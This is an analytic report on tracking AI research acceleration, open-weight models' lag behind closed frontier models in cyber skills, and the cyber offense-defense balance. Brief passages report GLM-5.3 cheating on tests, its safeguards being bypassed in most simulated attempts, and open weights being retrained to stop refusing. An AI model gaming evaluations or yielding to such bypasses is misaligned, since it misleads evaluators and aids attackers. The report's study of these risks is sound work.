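Later scores weaken the case that the whole frontier sped up. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 23 October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Lee also gives GPT-6 Astra 166, so the top score was probably 166 or 167. Epoch AI's trend line, extended from June, reaches 167 that same week. From October 2025 to October 2026, the frontier gained only 16 or 17 points, close to its earlier pace of 15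 a year.

Anthropic's private index and Epoch AI's public one use different benchmarks, which may explain some of the disagreement. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more work by agents, while high scores on Epoch AI's depend more on mathematics. Todd would watch Anthropic's index more closely, since coding agents are more useful for building better AI. Together, the indexes suggest that Anthropic's progress sped up on some skills that matter for AI research, but they don't show that progress sped up across the whole frontier.

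Todd also suggests watching the price of renting AI chips. It had been falling by about 30 percent a year as chips became more efficient, but rose by 30 percent in the four months before Todd wrote in spring 2026. If better software lets each chip do more valuable work, companies should be willing to pay more to rent it. The price is hard for a developer to manipulate, but also rises when chips are scarce or when more customers start using the same software.

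A company's description of its pace can hide how close it is to a threshold. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR used figures in the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more, because no existing measure can distinguish 1.97 from 2.

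### How long a faster pace takes to show

Suppose an analyst can distinguish a difference of 4 ECI points from noise. If progress doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, scores pull away from the old trend at 14 points a year. They are 4 points ahead after 4/14 of a year, or 3.4 months. If the pace rises by only a quarter, to 17.5 points a year, the gap grows by 3.5 points a year and takes about 14 months to reach 4 points. In general,

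detection time in years = *d* / (*v* × (*k* − 1))

where *d* is the smallest detectable difference, *v* is the old pace in points a year, and *k* is how many times faster the new pace is.

| New pace compared with the old | Points a year | Months until scores are 4 points ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 16.8 | 17 |
| 1.25 times | 17.5 | 14 |
| 1.4 times | 19.6 | 9 |
| 2 times | 28 | 3.4 |
| 3 times | 42 | 1.7 |

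The early stages of a takeoff are the hardest to see because the acceleration is still small. In spring 2026 Todd thought AI was probably making researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. A speedup that small would take 17 months to show up in the index, and AI's help to researchers would probably have grown a good deal by then.

An acceleration is also likely to be gradual. If the pace climbs steadily from 14 to 28 points a year over twelve months, scores after *t* years will be 7*t*² points above the old trend. That gap reaches 4 points after about nine months, when the pace is already nearly 25 points a year.

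An acceleration is harder to detect in real data than in the example. Thirteen reasoning models set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks, and a change of pace can't show up until the next record. Scores also scatter around the trend line. Epoch AI publishes a band that should contain the next record model 90 percent of the time if the trend continues, and in late 2026 its upper edge was about six points above the line. If the pace of progress had doubled on 9 June 2026, a model exactly on the new, steeper line would have stayed inside that band until about mid-November. Several models in a row above the old trend line would be stronger evidence than one, but they would take longer to arrive. If developers use their best models internally for months before release, public scores will show the change even later.

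### Discoveries in mathematics and algorithms

Developers can train models for a benchmark, so METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* looked instead at new discoveries, whose answers weren't available to train on. It gathered records up to August 2026 and checked whether the rate of discovery had changed, especially after January 2026. It found some acceleration in mathematics, no clear acceleration in algorithm optimization, and a sharp rise in the discovery of software vulnerabilities.

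For mathematics, METR counted solutions to problems on lists that predate the AI systems. One is a list of 100 open problems that the mathematician Ben Green has kept since 2018. People resolved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In 2026, AI helped settle one more problem and half of another. It also helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list. METR considered these three results weak evidence, because the lists are short and people solve few of the problems in any year.

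Paul Erdős left behind a larger set of problems. The number solved per year rose in 2024 and again in 2026, when AI produced many of the solutions. However, METR had to estimate when each problem was solved from the year of the paper cited for it, which the list's maintainer warns against. METR also had no good explanation for the 2024 increase. New papers are easier to count. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. But AI makes papers easier to write, so the number of discoveries may not have doubled.

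METR also examined seven records of progress in algorithms. The one closest to AI research is nanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Participants made little progress between January and August 2025 and have improved the record regularly since. They credited AI in five improvements, which together account for a fairly small share of the total progress. In a similar contest to train an image classifier, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 percent, which is not unusual for that contest. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, with no sign of a recent change.

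METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle", since researchers have repeatedly reported that AI is good at optimization. One possible explanation is that people have spent much more on AI for other kinds of discovery. Another is secrecy, because a company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason not to publish it. METR also notes that Anthropic limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help with frontier model development, so some outsiders may be working with weaker tools than the company's own staff. The absence of a bend in public records is therefore only moderate evidence that progress inside the companies has not accelerated.

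The results of October to December 2026 remove most of the doubt about mathematics. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on Smale's list, Hilbert's 1900 list and the Millennium Prize list. METR had found the Hilbert and Millennium lists too sparse to show any trend, because the last dated solution to a Hilbert problem was in 1998 and only one Millennium problem had been solved. AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proved VP ≠ VNP and disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, all within about two months. A change in how people count solutions could not explain these results.

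These results do little directly to make AI training cheaper. The work that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis gives a faster method for certain logic problems when they are large enough, but training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices and adjusting weights. The proof that VP ≠ VNP shows that no efficient method of a certain kind exists, so it gives engineers no new algorithm to use. Even direct improvements to training code can have small effects. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one matrix-multiplication routine 23 percent faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

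The indirect effect could be larger if AI's skill at finding proofs carries over to training algorithms. Progress in contests such as nanoGPT should then start to speed up, and updating METR's series would be an easy way to check.

### Four models of automated AI research

Even a clear acceleration would leave open what happens next. At CSET's 2025 workshop, participants kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues describe four:

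| Model | What happens as AI does more of the research | Later pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI overcomes each bottleneck, and its improvements compound | Keeps rising |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more, but each round of work yields too little to drive the next | Levels off early |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks resist automation and hold back the rest | Faster than before, but manageable |
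| Expanding pie | Further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do | Possibly very fast |

At first, all four models make nearly the same prediction, that AI takes over some tasks and research goes somewhat faster. A doubling of Anthropic's pace fits both the start of an explosion and the Amdahl's law model with most coding automated. The likelihood ratio between the models is therefore close to 1 in the early years, when a warning would be most useful.

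Researchers' daily work may distinguish an expanding pie from an explosion better than the pace of progress does. In an expanding pie, people who no longer write code would keep finding new and difficult work that AI can't do, while in an explosion they would find less and less of it. A company could check this by recording every few months which tasks still need people and whether those tasks existed a year earlier.

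CSET found that people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can both explain away contrary evidence. If AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, the slow camp may see a limit to its general intelligence, while the fast camp blames the software connecting the model to the computer. If AI automates another set of research tasks, the fast camp expects this to speed up the automation of the rest. The slow camp can answer that the automated tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so research will only reach the next obstacle sooner.

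### What the fast and slow camps agreed on

Two groups with opposing forecasts have looked for evidence that would distinguish between their views. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity did. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, they say they looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

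Their agreement rules out several popular signposts. Both groups thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if AI still sometimes failed to book a flight in 2029. High scores and everyday blunders therefore would not favor one group's view over the other's. This supports CSET's finding, at least for the evidence people most often cite.

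They did agree that if someone developed and deployed "strong AGI" within a decade, the normal-technology view would have failed or stopped being useful. Strong AGI here means AI that can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Both are poor warnings, because strong AGI would arrive after most of the decisions that depend on the forecast, and the essay sets no threshold for recursive self-improvement.

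Two predictions that both groups shared are now in doubt. The first was that automating parts of AI research would speed it up, "but not dramatically so", before strong AGI. METR estimates a doubling at Anthropic, which counts as dramatic under the company's own policy, though the essay doesn't define "dramatically". The second was that AI would still not be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026, a Claude model found the core of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis without human input. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that mathematics is unusually easy to check and is not the kind of science they had in mind.

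Both groups were probably too cautious on these points, Narayanan and Kapoor more so. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035 and considered 2027 plausible, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it soon. The discoveries of late 2026 therefore favor the fast view, but nobody can calculate by how much, because neither group published a probability for them in advance.

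### A definition of acceleration with numbers

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot study, gives an example of a more precise prediction. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023, which would be a threefold acceleration.

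Effective compute accounts for both better algorithms and more computing power by measuring how much more computing an older method would have needed to match a newer model. If the newer model used twice the computing, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. A threefold acceleration is a very large change because the growth compounds. If effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

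METR's definition fixes a period, a threshold and a deadline, but it relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge when two models have the same economic value, because no company can train a model with 2018 methods and a million times the original computing power just to make the comparison. Growth in spending on chips also counts toward the total, so meeting the definition would not prove that AI had caused the acceleration. The signal would also come late, since a pace exactly three times the old one has to last the full two years. By the earlier calculation, a tripling would stand out from the noise on the ECI in less than two months, plus the wait for new models.

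Eight AI forecasting experts gave a threefold acceleration a median probability of 20 percent, and ten superforecasters, who have outstanding records on other questions, gave it 8 percent. METR also asked how various test results would change their estimates. If AI beat people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters would raise their estimate to 18 percent, while the experts would raise theirs only to 20.5 percent. Both groups said they would learn little if AI beat people on a benchmark of day-long research tasks, since many of them already expected that by 2027.

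## Measuring how long frontier capabilities take to reach open models

While a dangerous capability exists only in closed models, the companies that run them can monitor and ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. They lose that control once someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, because anyone can then copy the file, train it to stop refusing requests, and run it on private machines. The diffusion lag therefore determines how much time defenders and governments have to prepare after a capability first appears, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls "preparation time" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Estimates for 2026 range from about two months to more than eight, partly because analysts tested different skills and counted the months differently.

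### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner named this period the adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when attackers can do it. Toner wants governments to use the time to build defenses, for example by helping infrastructure operators improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

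The argument depends on two cost trends. Training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, so governments can keep track of the few companies that do it, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. Inspectors could start by guarding a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Trying to keep a dangerous AI capability from criminals forever would become just as invasive, and Toner thinks it would fail anyway.

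Pilz, Heim and Brown explained in 2023 why new capabilities tend to appear at a few large companies first and spread later. Cheaper chips and better algorithms let more developers reach a given level of performance, but they also let the biggest spenders reach higher performance.

If open developers relied only on the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability, they would probably trail the leaders by years. Suppose the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then take about two years to catch up. But in Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) less than six months after GPT-5's release. It used about an eleventh of the training compute, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Open developers are either finding large efficiency gains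 of their own or getting something else from the leaders, such as their methods or their models' outputs.

The buffer can be longer than the diffusion lag. If testers foresee a capability three months before any model has it, and open models take five months to match the first closed one, defenders have eight months. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving meaningful help. The buffer shrinks if nobody tests for a capability until long after release. Toner also warns that the buffer may be too short if several threats arrive at once.

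### How an eight-point gap becomes four months or eight

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it estimated that the gap had averaged four months since the start of the year, or 8 points, with a 90 percent interval from 7 to 11 points.

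The four-month figure uses a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with an older closed model if the open one scores higher in at least 5 percent of the resamplings that it uses for its error bars. Under this rule, a model with few test results can look closer to the frontier simply because its score is less certain. Stricter definitions give longer lags for the same period:

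| How the gap becomes months | Lag |
|---|---|
| Go back to the last leader that was not clearly better | 4 months |
| Go back to the last leader with a lower score | 6 months |
| Divide 8 points by 14 points a year | 7 months |
| Time the frontier took to gain 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 8.5 months |

A defender who would suffer badly from preparing too late should plan on a lag of four months. A government that is counting on the lag to give it time should not quote eight and a half months without explaining how it arrived at that figure.

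The change from three months to four is poor evidence that the lag is growing. The earlier average covers almost three years and the later one only five months. Refitting the index has also changed its scale. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were about 6 points apart in the October table but less than 3 apart in the May one.

Other analysts measure the lag on the day an open model comes out. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from Artificial Analysis and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. If a new best open model comes out every three months and is two months behind at release, the lag averages three and a half months and peaks at five. Measuring on release day therefore gives a shorter lag than Epoch AI's daily averages,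 even when nothing else differs.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an earlier Artificial Analysis index and found that release-day lags ranged from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI used its own tests and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The choice of tests changed the estimate for that model by almost six months.

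In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and report that the time open models took to catch each era's first closed model halved from one era to the next. Open models needed 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, but GLM-5.2 needed six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is well short of a halving. The trend also rests on only three eras, and the researchers chose the eras, models and benchmarks themselves. Their description of a cycle is more useful than the halving. A closed developer jumps ahead with a new method and others work out how to copy it, so a single short lag may only mean that a cycle is ending.

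### Three measurements of the cyber lag

Defenders care more about the lag in particular dangerous skills than about the general lag, and cybersecurity has the most data. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* reports that Lyptus Research measured Z.ai's earlier GLM-5. Epoch AI measured GLM-5.3, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the result.

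| Measured by | Open model | Tests | Closed models for comparison | Reported lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research | GLM-5 (February) | 291 tasks timed by professionals | Frontier up to GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | Simulated company networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
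| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August) | About fifteen benchmarks | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's two results show that open models lag further behind on longer tasks. The short tasks each test a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a website, while the simulated networks require a whole attack. One of the networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on short tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model from seven months earlier that was not a leader in cyber skills. AISI can't tell whether the open models stall because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan. It also has far fewer networks than short tasks, so it treats the longer lag on the networks as weaker evidence.

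The measured lag also depends on how much computing testers allow, which they usually limit in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* reports that in the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a cyber time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the study's recent doubling time of 5.7 months, that difference equals about ten months of progress. A comparison that gave the closed model more tokens than the open one could therefore be wrong by more than the entire lag. AISI guarded against this by giving every model the same budget of 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short task. It found the same matches when it raised the limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks.

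However, attackers budget in money, and open models are cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one Claude run. The lag might be shorter at equal cost, but AISI did not measure this.

Epoch AI's estimate is longer largely because it counted back from October, although Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. On Epoch AI's cyber version of the ECI, GLM-5.3 scored 160, according to Mantell and Stewart, while GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April. When GLM-5.3 was released, the lag was between four and six months. The index draws mainly on tests of building exploits, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains, and some models' scores come from only a few tests.

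A single benchmark can show no lag even when another does. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 trailed both models on a test that also required developing exploits.

Counted from release, the three models were 5.7 months behind in February, four to seven in June and four to six in August. These figures show no clear trend within 2026. AISI has evidence that the lag has shrunk since 2025, when it found open models six to ten months behind. AISI made both measurements, which removes many of the differences between studies, but the ranges overlap and it never published the earlier results in full. The open models of 2026 were probably about five months behind in cyber skills at release, somewhat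 less than those of 2025.

AISI had cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the large jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. GLM-5.3 scored within two points of GPT-5.5 about four months after GPT-5.5's release. Those jumps did not give the closed companies a much longer lead.

### What distorts the lag

Tuning to public benchmarks probably makes open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If that ratio held for Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a less familiar test, which involves reasoning from photos about how to assemble IKEA furniture. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable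 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their own benchmarks.

Models can also cheat during a test, which makes them look stronger than they are. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes such a case in tests by the security company Irregular. But testers often run open models on another company's servers, and a badly configured server makes a model look weaker than it is.

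Distillation, by contrast, shortens the real lag as well as the measured one. A follower can collect a closed model's worked solutions and train on them, which takes much less work than learning to produce them by trial and error. The resulting model tends to be strongest on the kinds of task the follower collected. If those tasks resemble benchmark questions, its scores will make it look more capable in general than it is.

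None of these measurements shows how much distillation affects the lag. One test would be to compare how quickly open models catch up with closed models that anyone can query and with those that only a few partners can use. If distillation matters a lot, the restricted models should stay ahead for longer. The events of 2026 don't settle the question, because Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, but OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at cyber tasks, the same month.

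When a developer holds a model back, the measured lag also depends on whose access it is counted from. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help. GLM-5.3 came out about six months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, under five months after selected partners did, and under three months after the public got a Claude model of similar strength. The partners used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders outside the programme knew what was coming but had much less time with a model of this strength. These intervals probably understate the lag somewhat, because Epoch AI's cyber index puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview.

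Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the finding fits AISI's experience with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused a few cyber tasks until testers repeated the request.

Not everyone can use a model at scale once its weights are published. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts GLM-5.2 at 750 billion parameters, far too large for a home computer. Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that it runs on eight Nvidia H200 chips "in a warehouse somewhere", where no AI company can watch what users do with it. A criminal group could obtain those chips. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could build a working attack on the Firefox browser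 with about $1,000 of computing.

Mass use requires far more hardware, since a thousand such servers need 8,000 advanced chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a November edition of *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A planner who worries about lone attackers could also track this longer lag, which shows when a capability no longer requires a server.

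### What could change the lag suddenly

The lag would start to grow if the leading open developers stopped publishing their weights, as Meta has. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the frontier in 2024, by Raschka's count, but Epoch AI lists its Muse Spark of April 2026 as available only through a service. Open models kept improving because Chinese developers had taken the lead in them by then.

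If the Chinese developers closed their models as well, Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain available, and the lag would grow by a day every day until someone else released a better open model. The best American open model in December was Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 days for Kimi. The open lag could therefore grow from three months towards six.

An early sign would be developers waiting longer to publish a model's weights after announcing it. Z.ai said in August that it would delay GLM-5.3's public release by about two weeks for security checks and at first limit its most sensitive cyber functions to selected users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. It then published the weights. A wait of several months would be stronger evidence, as would a developer offering its best model only as a service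 and publishing only weaker ones. Alibaba already offers some of its strongest Qwen models only as a service.

Theft could cut the lag to almost nothing. If thieves published a closed model's weights, testers would soon notice a downloadable model whose answers closely matched the closed model's. Benchmarks would not reveal a theft by a government that kept the weights secret. The best evidence would be inside the developer's network, such as very large transfers out of the servers that hold the weights, and the developer might not tell anyone.

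A rival's sudden improvement without a new large training run is weaker evidence of theft, because legitimate work can produce the same pattern. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training, the training that follows the main run. Its results on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled within about two months, and Z.ai had not expected cyber ability to develop so fast. Anyone monitoring only large training runs would have missed this improvement.

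A research speed-up that closed companies kept to themselves would lengthen the lag, but the usual measure, the look-back lag, would be slow to show it. Suppose open models are seven months and 8 points behind, both sides gain 14 points a year, and the closed companies then double their pace. For the next seven months, open models would still be passing levels that the leaders had reached before the change, so the look-back lag would stay at seven months while the gap in points doubled to 16. A year after the change, the look-back lag would still be only about nine and a half months.

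The gap in points is therefore the earlier sign, especially if it widens after several closed releases in a row. Bogaart and colleagues reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. One record score is not enough to establish a speed-up, and the next few open releases will show whether the gap is widening.

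## Judging whether AI favors cyber attackers or defenders

Capability tests measure how well a model can find software flaws, but the offense–defense balance also depends on who uses the model first and how fast each side acts on the results. Suppose a new model can find 50 serious flaws in a widely used program. If the maintainers use the model first and customers install the fixes within a week, the program becomes safer. If criminals use the model first, or customers take three months to install the fixes, the program becomes more dangerous, even though the model's score on a hacking test is the same.

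### What happens when both sides get better tools

Strategists often describe the balance as a ratio, such as $3 million of attack to overcome $1 million of defense, which implies that $6 million would overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the ratio can change as both sides invest more. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because invaders go around it, but a defender with twice the money can wall off the whole border.

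Their model of cyberattacks is about zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders do not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them at random, and defenders independently find *D*. The expected number of zero-days is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 20, the defenders miss about 80 percent of the attackers' 20, leaving 16 zero-days. If each side finds 50, there are 25 zero-days. If each finds 80, the number falls back to 16, because the defenders miss only about 20 percent of the flaws the attackers find. Better tools on both sides therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

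The model treats a flaw as harmless once defenders find it, but in practice someone has to write a fix and users have to install it. The last column below shows the results if defenders fix only half of the flaws they find before attackers can use them.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable by attackers if defenders fix everything they find | Usable if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 18 |
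| 50 | 25 | 38 |
| 80 | 16 | 48 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

In this version, the advantage returns to defenders only if they fix more than half of the flaws they find. Even that may be optimistic, because publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but developers who use AI to write more code will probably add some. Their model also assumes that the two sides search independently, which favors attackers. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which defenders can then fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore thought the short-term effect of automated searching was ambiguous, but expected defenders to win eventually if they could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared.

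A planner could estimate how close defenders are to that point by comparing separate searches, much as ecologists estimate a fish population from the overlap between two catches. If two teams each find 40 flaws in a program and 10 are the same, the program has about 40 × 40 / 10 = 160 flaws, and each team has found a quarter of them. If 32 are the same, the estimate is 50 flaws, and each team has found 80 percent. The teams would have to use different models and methods, since similar tools would find many of the same flaws even when many others remained.

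### Why installing fixes is the bottleneck

*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), by a researcher at CSET, collects arguments that attackers have the advantage and arguments that defenders do, then examines how AI would change them. It finds no single answer, partly because the question has several meanings. If AI made all cyber operations cheaper, defenders would save more money because they spend more. Attackers could use their savings to attack more often, and those attacks might steal more data but disable fewer critical systems. Planners have to decide which outcome matters to them before they can choose a measure.

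Defenders have some advantages that AI does not remove. They design the systems, so they can slow suspicious connections or require a person's approval before anyone deletes important files. They can also run powerful AI on large servers, while an intruder may have to work on a small scale to avoid notice. Defenders' main difficulty is reliability, since a faulty fix can cause the damage it was meant to prevent. Attackers can tolerate more errors but depend more on new ideas. AI that does routine security work without mistakes would therefore help defenders more than AI that has brilliant ideas but often fails.

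Many fixes also require a restart, so administrators put them off. This delay matters more as attackers speed up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites 2017 research which found that turning a flaw into a working exploit took about three weeks on average. If attackers started when the fix came out, a company that took 30 days to install it would have been exposed for about nine days. If AI cut the attackers' time to one day, the company would be exposed for 14 days even if it halved its own time to 15. Faster attacks could then add at most one more day, so the length of exposure would depend almost entirely on how quickly the company installed the fix.

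CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* reaches a similar result with a model of how flaws and fixes spread. If people could write both exploits and fixes instantly, 30 percent more systems would be exposed after a hundred days than without that ability. Installing fixes five times as fast would cut the peak number of exposed flaws by about a quarter.

Lohn's 2025 report described layered defenses, which make an intruder get past several barriers, as promising even against many intelligent attackers. By December, Lohn was less hopeful, warning in an article that this strategy could break down against attackers who adapt and work on a large scale (summarized in CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity*, 2025).

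Practitioners disagree as well. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos said that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) thought that established security controls could largely contain the threat. Both views could be right, because effective controls protect only the organizations that use them.

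### Strong and weak defenders

The balance may differ from one organization to the next. An article in Lawfare argues that AI makes the least difference when governments attack large, rich organizations, because those organizations have more data about their own networks and AI models usually get better with more data. According to the article, AI should calm cyber conflict between states on the whole. But as attacks get harder, a government might gamble on a single dramatic strike, which could cause an unintended escalation.

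Small organizations are in a worse position. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that a shortage of skilled people used to limit the number of attacks, and that AI could remove this limit. Weak defenses may have been good enough when few criminals had the time to exploit them. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with people at offensive tasks and concluded, in the words of their title, that *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

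*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that AI has traditionally helped defenders but lists the rising cost of running frontier models among the changes that could favor attackers. Higher costs may hurt defenders more because they have to protect a whole network, while an attacker needs only one way in.

A national average could therefore look steady while banks became safer and small hospitals became more exposed to attack. Useful monitoring would report large and small organizations separately.

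### How fast offensive skill is growing

AISI measures offensive skill with time horizons, as METR does for software engineering. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time of these horizons at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026, with the later estimate measured from late 2024.

Other researchers have made similar estimates. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 study that found about five months. The Decoder reported that the Lyptus study found 9.8 months for the period since 2019 and 5.7 months for the period since 2024.

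| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Peters, June 2025 | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

Growth has probably sped up, since Lyptus found a faster recent pace within a single study. The drop in AISI's doubling-time estimate from 8 to 4.7 months is weaker evidence, because the earlier estimate used even fewer models. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

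The estimates agree much better on how fast AI is improving than on how skilled it is. Peters put the best 50 percent horizon at six minutes in mid-2025, and Lyptus put it at about three hours for models from February 2026. Together, those two figures would imply a doubling time of around seven weeks. But Peters allowed only one attempt at each task and used different tests, so most of that increase may come from the difference in methods.

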